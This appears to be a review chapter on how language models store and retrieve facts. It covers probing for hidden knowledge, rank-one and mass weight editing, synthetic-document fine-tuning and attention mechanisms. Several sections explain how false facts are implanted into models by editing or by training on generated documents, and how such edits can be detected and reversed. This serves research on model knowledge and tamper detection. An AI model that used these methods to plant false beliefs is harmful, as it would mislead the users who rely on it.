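Sometimes a probe can recover the right answer from a model's activations when the model outputs a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues deliberately induced such errors with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. On 11,891 of these prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. The linear map for the relation, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

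Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether the same thing happens with ordinary questions. They say a model has hidden knowledge if its activations rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably than its output probabilities do. For each question, they score a ranking by

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each wrote 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. The researchers added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. They then scored every candidate answer in several ways, including the probability that the model would write it and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether it was correct. The probe was a linear classifier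 that read the model's activations after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. It was trained on data from about 2,000 other questions.

One question asked who produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
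| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe had a higher K than the best other method for every model and relation, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

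The probe had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from labelled examples of the same four relations, while the other methods had no training. Another possible problem is that the researchers added answers from a database. These may differ in form from answers the model writes, and a probe might detect that difference.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise a broader doubt about claims of hidden knowledge. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. When a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, a probe scored the valid one higher in 96% of pairs, while the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for the valid one in 89%. Because the output scores were biased towards "yes", moving the cut-off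 between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-weight model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point.

This explanation doesn't directly apply to the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. In addition, Villuri and colleagues studied logic rather than recall. Their more relevant finding is that, when models write free answers, ten simple features of the answer's text can predict correctness as well as a probe does. A study of hidden knowledge therefore needs to compare its probe with a predictor that uses only the text.

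### Recognising and producing a fact

Part of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured is between producing an answer and recognising one. The probe reads activations that the model computed after being given an answer, so it tests recognition. In every setting, asking the model whether a candidate answer was true also worked better than using the probability that the model would write it.

Davidson and colleagues found that models recognise invented facts before they can produce them. They measured this generation-verification gap by asking the models questions, without access to activations. They gave equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model that accepts everything scores only 50%. The training sentences contained neither generation nor verification questions, so the models hadn't practised one task more than the other. The training loss fell steadily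 throughout and did not reveal the gap. One likely reason for it is that judging an answer requires choosing between two options, while writing a name requires choosing the right token from the whole vocabulary at every step.

A fact that a model can recognise but not produce may therefore be only partly learned, rather than blocked on its way to the output. Gottesman and Geva's recovery of lost answers is stronger evidence of blocking, because the model itself produced the answers once its vectors skipped the later layers.

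### Has the probe learned the property itself?

A powerful enough probe could learn a task from any activations that identify the word, whether or not the model represents the property in question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can only memorise them. Then

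selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on grammatical categories such as noun and verb, using activations from ELMo, a language model from before the transformer became standard. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it did nearly as well on the control task's meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

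*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted the control method to geography by shuffling the correct answers among the places. For the country probe, this control is most useful if the same cities appear in training and testing. If the test cities are new, any probe's control accuracy will be near chance, because the shuffled countries can't be predicted. Testing on new cities already prevents the probe from relying on memorised answers, though it could still use clues such as spelling.

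A probe's accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations, because the probe must identify a word to look up its label, and words are easier to identify in some layers than others. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower, perhaps because the probe relied more on word identity there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

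### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can have high selectivity even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the activations. The model may use only one of these directions, or none. To test whether it uses a probe's direction, researchers change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes as expected.

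Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this for people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. They took the vector at the last token of a name and replaced its component along the probe's direction v with the one from another person's vector:

new vector = old vector + ( v · other − v · old ) v

If the model uses the direction v, swapping the values along v between two people should make the model place someone born in the 1920s in the other person's birth decade. Emneby and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and a direction they trained to make the swap succeed.

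| Direction | Squared error in reading the year (guessing the average = 1) | Squared error in the model's decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error in the last column is also 13.7 without any swap, so the direction from the probe that predicted the year most accurately made no difference to the model's answer.

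The reason lies in how linear regression sets its weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

weight = covariance with the year / ( variance + penalty )

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the year of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the meaningless direction gets the larger weight. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.001.

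Emneby and colleagues scored these probes on the same 8,000 people used to fit them, which makes the ordinary probe look more accurate than it is. But they saw the same pattern in a small transformer whose every possible input they could test, so chance in the sample isn't the whole explanation. The successful swaps were also far from complete, with the typical error (after taking square roots) falling from 3.7 decades to 2.7.

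A good intervention changes only what it is meant to change. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a test from the RAVEL dataset in which researchers transfer part of Tokyo's activations to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Replacing the whole activation vector would change both answers and show only that the vector matters.

Even a successful intervention can give a wrong picture of how the model normally works. Hernandez and colleagues inverted their linear maps to calculate how to change Miles Davis's vector so that GPT-J would answer that he played the guitar. Such edits worked 81% of the time on average, although the maps predicted the model's normal answers only 59% of the time. An edit can evidently change the answer through a computation that the map doesn't describe. A failed edit doesn't prove that the model never used the vector,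 because in later layers attention may already have carried the original information to other tokens.

### Where the information came from

A country probe that succeeds at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B shows that the vector there contains the country, or at least something that predicts it. As in causal tracing, that vector includes everything the network has added to it up to that point.

Training a separate probe for each layer shows where the country becomes readable, but not how it got there. If accuracy jumps at layer 10, the feed-forward weights in that layer may have supplied the country, attention may have copied it from an earlier token, or the layer may have rearranged information that a linear probe couldn't read before. The country may also have come from the prompt rather than the weights. If an earlier sentence says that the city is in France, attention can carry "France" to the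 next mention of the city, where a probe could read it just as well.

If the prompt contains only the city's name, the model can't have copied the country from the prompt. The fact could still have been stored in the embeddings, the attention matrices or the feed-forward layers, since any of these could produce a vector from which a probe can read the country. Testing which of them stored it requires changing the weights.

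## What editing the weights shows about where facts are

Meng and colleagues tested whether feed-forward layers store facts by using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to write new facts into them, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. They reasoned that if the model still gave the new fact when the prompt was reworded, and its other facts didn't change, the layer must work much as they had described.

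### Deriving the edit

ROME changes W, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, and treats it as a linear associative memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that W receives at the last token of the subject. The value v is the vector that W should return for k.

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has made the total squared error between WK and V as small as possible, which means that

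W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The new matrix W′ should keep this error as small as it can while returning exactly v for the new key. Adding the condition W′k = v, with a vector L of Lagrange multipliers, changes the equation to

W′ C = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit:

W′ = W + L ( C⁻¹k )ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then determines L:

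L = ( v − Wk ) / ( kᵀ C⁻¹ k )

The numerator is the gap between what the matrix should return and what it returns now. The change to W is a single outer product, or rank-one matrix. V does not appear in the result, so ROME can compute the change without knowing which facts the layer holds. It needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from the keys the layer computes on a sample of Wikipedia text.

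Take a memory with two dimensions in which W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The subject's key is (0.6, 0.8) and the target value is (1, 0). The gap is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and since the key has length one, L equals the gap. The new matrix is

W′ = [ 1.24, 0.32 ; −0.48, 0.36 ]

The edited matrix returns (1, 0) for the subject's key, as intended. It still maps the key (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the subject's, to itself. But it now maps the key (1, 0), which has an overlap of 0.6 with the subject's, to (1.24, −0.48).

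C reduces this kind of damage for keys that occur often. Suppose the memory had learned from nine keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), so that C = [ 9, 0 ; 0, 1 ]. After the edit, the memory still returns (1, 0) for the subject. The output for (1, 0) is now about (1.04, −0.08), much closer to its original value than when C was the identity, but the output for (0, 1) moves further from its original value, to (0.47, 0.06). ROME therefore changes outputs less for key directions that are common in ordinary text than for rare ones.

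In a real model, the key varies a little with the words before the subject, so Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 short random openings, put each in front of the subject's name and averaged the resulting keys. They used gradient descent to find the value, a layer output at the last subject token that makes the model predict "Paris". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

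### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. Specificity is how often the true answer still has the higher probability for related subjects that the edit should not affect, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

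| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only one of these methods to do well on all three measures. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It also wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, but it had done so before the edit too.

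The test is lenient because the new answer only has to score higher than one other answer, not be the model's top prediction. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, which is the weight-editing counterpart of the reversal curse. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### Many edits at once

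Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their version, MEMIT, no longer requires each new key to return exactly its target. It minimises the total error over old and new facts together, which gives the update

Δ = R K₁ᵀ ( C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ )⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and each column of R is the gap for one new fact. C₀ represents the old keys, again estimated from text, and a multiplier sets how much they count. If C₀ were the identity in the two-dimensional example, the output for the subject's key would be (0.8, 0.4), halfway between the old output and the target.

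MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where feed-forward layers mattered most in causal tracing. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit, because it changes the input to the next layer.

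| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME had started to deteriorate by 32 edits, and its final scores were no different from ranking the two answers at random. MEMIT deteriorated far less, though its specificity still fell by about ten points.

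### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of their tracing results. They tried the edit at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. It generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects.

That comparison uses averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same pattern holds for individual facts. If it does, each fact should be easier to edit at the layer that tracing shows matters most for it, which might be layer 17 for one fact and layer 5 for another.

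They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and applied ROME to each of them separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. For each edit they calculated how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it had achieved:

rewrite score = ( p_after − p_before ) / ( 1 − p_before )

They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, measured by restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They then tested how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

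| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. ROME and MEMIT also successfully edited many facts whose largest tracing effects were outside the layers these methods normally edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

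ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failures at that layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and specificity scores, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. They also tried other tasks where knowing a fact's location ought to help more, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing improved the prediction by at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest improvement came when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, a task designed to resemble tracing.

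ROME's algebra suggests why an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. The formula replaces Wk with v regardless of what Wk was. In the worked example, W was the identity matrix, which stores nothing about any landmark, and the edit still worked perfectly. Gradient descent also chooses v for its effect on the final answer, so it can compensate for what the other layers add. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer's output at the subject can control the answer, but not whether the original fact was stored in that layer or in another one.

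Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well. That would explain why edits work in many of them, but it would also mean that a successful edit can't show which layer held the fact before the edit.

Hase and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a large enough addition from one layer can override what several earlier or later layers contribute. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. They acknowledge that rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. They still accept causal tracing as a way to find where the activations carry a fact, but they think editing finds where an intervention can change the answer.

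Hochman and colleagues found that the vector for a name has to pass through several layers before the model can answer. They suggest that an edit works when it changes a necessary step in this process, which need not be where the weights store the fact. In one experiment that fits this explanation well, they waited until the vector for a name was good enough for the model to answer, then replaced it in all later layers with the vector for someone else. Both models lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. An edit that controls this vector should therefore control the answer, even if the information came from elsewhere.

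The researchers didn't test this explanation with edits. One test would be to edit each fact both at the layers its path needs and at layers the path can skip. If they are right, edits of the same size should work better at the necessary layers. Most facts had at least one backup path, though, which could blur the difference. In about a third of cases, they could join the start of one path to the end of another and still get the right answer.

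In both tracing and editing experiments, the last token of the subject is, on average, the best place to intervene. Hase and colleagues accept this part of the original account, although none of these studies tested it fact by fact. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that a particular layer holds a particular fact.

### Implied facts that don't change

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay for their tickets in euros. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. ROME does nothing to produce them. It chooses v so that the model answers "Paris" when asked for the city, but the model may still get the country from attributes that other layers add to the subject's vector.

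Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by using AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT, to insert 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested for that one indirectly, by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

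The edited models did poorly on all of these, even though the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world where the fact was true, split it into single statements and edited in every one. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of the fact without the rest.

When Slocum and colleagues put the false fact in the prompt instead, the same model usually applied it to the indirect tasks, except for the most implausible facts, so its reasoning ability wasn't the obstacle. A fact in the prompt is available as text at every step of an answer, whereas these edits seem to have changed the responses to a narrow set of inputs.

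It isn't always clear what else an edit should change. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. A one-sentence edit doesn't settle such questions, and the long descriptions were partly meant to do so.

### Damage from repeated edits

ROME and MEMIT preserve old facts only approximately, and the errors build up over successive edits. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit changed the output for (1, 0) to (1.24, −0.48). A second edit, again with C as the identity, can restore it to (1, 0). But because the two keys overlap, the second edit partly undoes the first, and the subject's key now returns (0.86, 0.29) instead of its target of (1, 0).

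*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to models one fact at a time and found two stages of damage. The models first gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, then collapsed. With ROME, every new edit succeeded until the collapse, so checking only the latest edit would have given no warning. MEMIT missed some edits, but its gradual stage lasted much longer, and a single bad edit was less likely to break the model.

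AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent this damage by restricting the direction of the change. It looks for directions that the old keys barely use, called their null space, and removes every other part of the update. Suppose all the old keys in the example lay along (1, 0). The null space would be the direction (0, 1), and the edited matrix would be

W′ = [ 1, 0.5 ; 0, 0 ]

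This returns (1, 0) for the subject's key (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. Fang and colleagues reported that models kept their general abilities through many more edits than with previous methods.

The protection works only if the old keys leave some directions unused. If the old keys in the example had pointed both ways, there would have been no room for an edit. In practice AlphaEdit accepts directions that the sampled keys use very little, so an edit can still damage facts missing from the sample. AlphaEdit also doesn't address ripple effects. Protecting other facts doesn't make the new fact usable, as the results of Slocum and colleagues show.

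### Scores under realistic conditions

Most early tests made edits look more successful than they were. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used edits to correct those a model got wrong. They scored the edited models both the way editing researchers usually did and the way other researchers test question answering.

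The usual editing test relies on teacher forcing. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), the tester puts the correct answer after the question, runs the model once and checks its prediction for each token of the answer. Even if the model gets the first token wrong, the correct one is in the input when it predicts the second. The test also stops where the correct answer ends, so anything the model would have written next isn't checked.

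In the realistic test, the model generated its own answer, including where it ended, and another language model judged the result. The prompt also included instructions that weren't part of the edit. The last column of the table gives the score on this test after 1,000 edits in sequence.

| Llama 3 8B | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
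| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

WISE and GRACE store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged. Across all the methods, single edits to Llama 2 7B succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% reported in earlier papers.

Without extra instructions in the prompt, ROME scored 95.4% when the tester cut the output to the length of the right answer, but only 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated or contradicted it. For example, one output began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

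After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average over the three models tested was only about 10%. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch, as its designers intended, but none of the methods Yang and colleagues tried with batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits. They didn't include AlphaEdit, so the table doesn't show how much its protection would help. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

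Specificity scores can also mislead. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports that, on one common way of scoring specificity, an unedited Llama 3 8B got 35.7% on about half of the test cases and 0% on the others. A low score on this measure therefore can't be interpreted without the unedited model's score. In the table of ROME's results on GPT-2 XL, for example, the effect of the edit is the drop from 78.1% to 75.4%.

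### Training on synthetic documents

Developers can also change what a model knows by training it further on text that treats a new fact as true, without choosing where in the network the fact should go. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary web text.

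Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and a persuasive prompt on three aspects of what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it stands by the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

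| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps to it under challenge | Activations resemble those for true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | No | No |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No | No |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

In one challenge, the prompt stated that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model generated arguments against the fact for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents often responded with counterarguments, citing details from those documents.

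The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Probes could also distinguish such facts from true ones. Much of the original information about gravity evidently remained in the model, and the wording of the question affected which law it used.

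Variety in the documents was important to the method's success, and training on paraphrases of one description generalised less well. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that varied biographies make facts easier to recall. The variety also complicates the comparison with AlphaEdit, which used only a list of short statements. The method's better results could come from the richer text, from freedom to change more of the network, or from both. Training only selected layers on the same documents would help separate these explanations.

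In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) later trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The copies scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of ability, but a side effect was that they were worse at telling real things from invented ones. The training also changed their activations. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong", which were rare when a copy discussed the fact it had learned but common for other false facts.

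Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the model treated the new fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It abandoned the fact more readily when challenged than the copies trained on one fact did. The new fact appeared only in the prompt, so the weights can't contain it. Instead, the model learned in training to treat whatever is in the tag as known. A model can therefore behave as though its weights store a fact that it has only read in the prompt.

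### Finding and reversing edits

A rank-one edit puts a new fact into the weights very differently from ordinary training, which builds up facts through many small changes. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used this difference to detect edits that someone might have made to spread false information. They assumed that an investigator has the edited model but not the original, and does not know which fact was changed.

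The researchers first tried to recover the new answer from the edited matrix. They made hundreds of example edits with ROME, inserted each edited matrix into the model and trained other weights in the same layer to output the answer the edit had introduced. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so any information about the answer had to come from the matrix. On edits not used in training, this method identified the answer 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. It worked nearly as well for kinds of relation that weren't in the training examples. An investigator would still need to know which matrix to examine.

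To reverse an edit, researchers used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of an edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Removing the few largest pieces should therefore remove most of the edit while leaving most of the matrix intact.

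| Model | Original answer restored, at best |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% |

In Llama 3, the similarity for the largest piece was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. The researchers therefore had to remove more pieces to get a good result, which also removed some of the original matrix. Even so, the reversed model did as well as the edited one on six tests of general language ability.

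The same operation can reveal whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model produced for the same unrelated text. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 with its original weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The difference was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 with its original weights and 1.84 with edited ones.

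Removing the edit brings the matrix back to roughly its earlier state, so the original answer would return no matter where the model had stored the fact. Its return therefore doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact. The large pieces show that an edited fact can dominate a matrix in a way that facts learned in training apparently don't, which is another reason to be cautious about treating edits as a guide to how models normally store facts.

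## How attention finds and links information in the text

To use a fact from the prompt, the model has to fetch it from the activations at the words that state it, and attention heads do the fetching. Each head shares out its attention according to how well the keys match the current query, then averages the values by those shares:

output(i) = Σ over j ≤ i of share(i, j) × value(j)

If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 1 before the softmax, their attention weights are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the head copies the first position's value almost unchanged. The head retrieves the right fact only if the key at the position holding that fact matches the query, and several mechanisms can produce that match.

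### Induction heads

Repetition is the simplest case. If a text introduces "Marta Rossi" and later mentions "Marta" again, "Rossi" is a likely next word, even though the weights contain no information about this Marta. A single attention layer can't find "Rossi" by matching names, because a key computed from "Rossi" alone contains nothing that matches "Marta". Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models solve this with a pair of heads, one in each layer, and the head in the second layer is called an induction head.

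*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) describes the heads' matrices as linear associative memories. In an example where "Marta" and "Rossi" are each one token, their embeddings, a and b, have length one and are nearly perpendicular.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Rossi" it adds Φa, where Φ is the matrix the head applies to whatever it copies. The residual stream there becomes b + Φa, which records that "Marta" came just before "Rossi".
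2. At the second "Marta", the induction head computes the query a. Its key matrix maps Φa back to a, so the key at "Rossi" is also close to a. The two match with a score of a · a = 1, while other positions score close to zero. Larger weights can widen this gap until "Rossi" gets nearly all the attention.
3. The head copies the value at "Rossi" to the current position and converts it into the output vector for "Rossi", which raises that token's score.

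The first step depends on how the model encodes position. Wang and Sato studied a two-layer model after a single training update. When each position has its own fixed vector, the link from a position to the one before it weakens in proportion to 1/t, where t is the position in the text, so the mechanism can miss patterns that appear late. With relative positions ("one token back"), the link is equally strong everywhere. Most current models use a rotation that also encodes relative position.

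### Retrieval heads

An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but a question rarely ends with the exact words that precede its answer in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy an answer from anywhere in a long text. They inserted a sentence (the "needle") into unrelated text and asked about it. One needle was that the best way to enjoy San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

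As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token the model is writing. The head's score is

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Across the models they tested, from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed, and 45% to 73% scored zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained for long texts, 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every test. Other retrieval heads responded only to some needles, or to some of the words in them.

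To find out whether models need these heads, the researchers switched them off. Disabling the top 50, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest heads were disabled, the model often gave part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park. As more were disabled, it gave fluent but false answers.

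Because the score measures copying, removing high-scoring heads predictably harms a copying test, so results on other tasks are more informative. In Mistral 7B, disabling retrieval heads cut scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference on exam and mathematics questions when the model answered immediately, but it considerably hurt performance when the model first wrote out its reasoning, because the model then overlooked details in the question. The copying score would still miss a head that retrieves information that the model then expresses in different words.

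Retrieval heads seem to form during the original training, before developers extend a model to longer texts. Heads' retrieval scores in a base model had a correlation above 0.8 with their scores in versions trained further from it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), by a different team, builds on this work. It uses the same needle test and retrieval score, and aims to improve models on long texts by optimising the heads.

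### Keeping track of who has what

Copying isn't enough when a text mentions several similar things. After "Ann has the key, Bob has the map", a model could copy either object when it has to say what Bob has. To choose correctly, it must link each owner to their object, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with matching vectors. In their account, the activations for pair number k are sums:

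owner's vector = vector for the name + owner mark(k)

object's vector = vector for the object + object mark(k)

The model finds what Bob has by matching his mark to an object's mark. If this is right, swapping the marks on "key" and "map" should make the model answer that Ann has the map, even though the text is unchanged.

They tested this in LLaMA 30B with prompts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries. They estimated the difference between the first and second marks by averaging activations over 500 samples, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's.

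| Marks exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of marks restores the right answers because the pairs match again. The random vectors show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

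The marks are also fairly general. In a test with three people and three countries, marks taken from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for marks from the same task and 33% for guessing. Marks from short biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound information by a different mechanism.

### Pointers

Matching marks explain how a head could find the right object, but not the order of the model's steps. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that Llama 3 70B first locates the answer and then retrieves the word.

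In their account, the model answers the example with two lookups. While reading, it gives each person and object an order number, and the vector at "map" also receives Bob's number, "second person". When the prompt ends with "Bob has the", Bob's number reaches the last token and matches the copy at "map". This first lookup returns only the object's number, "second object". The model then uses that number as a pointer in a second lookup, which fetches the word "map".

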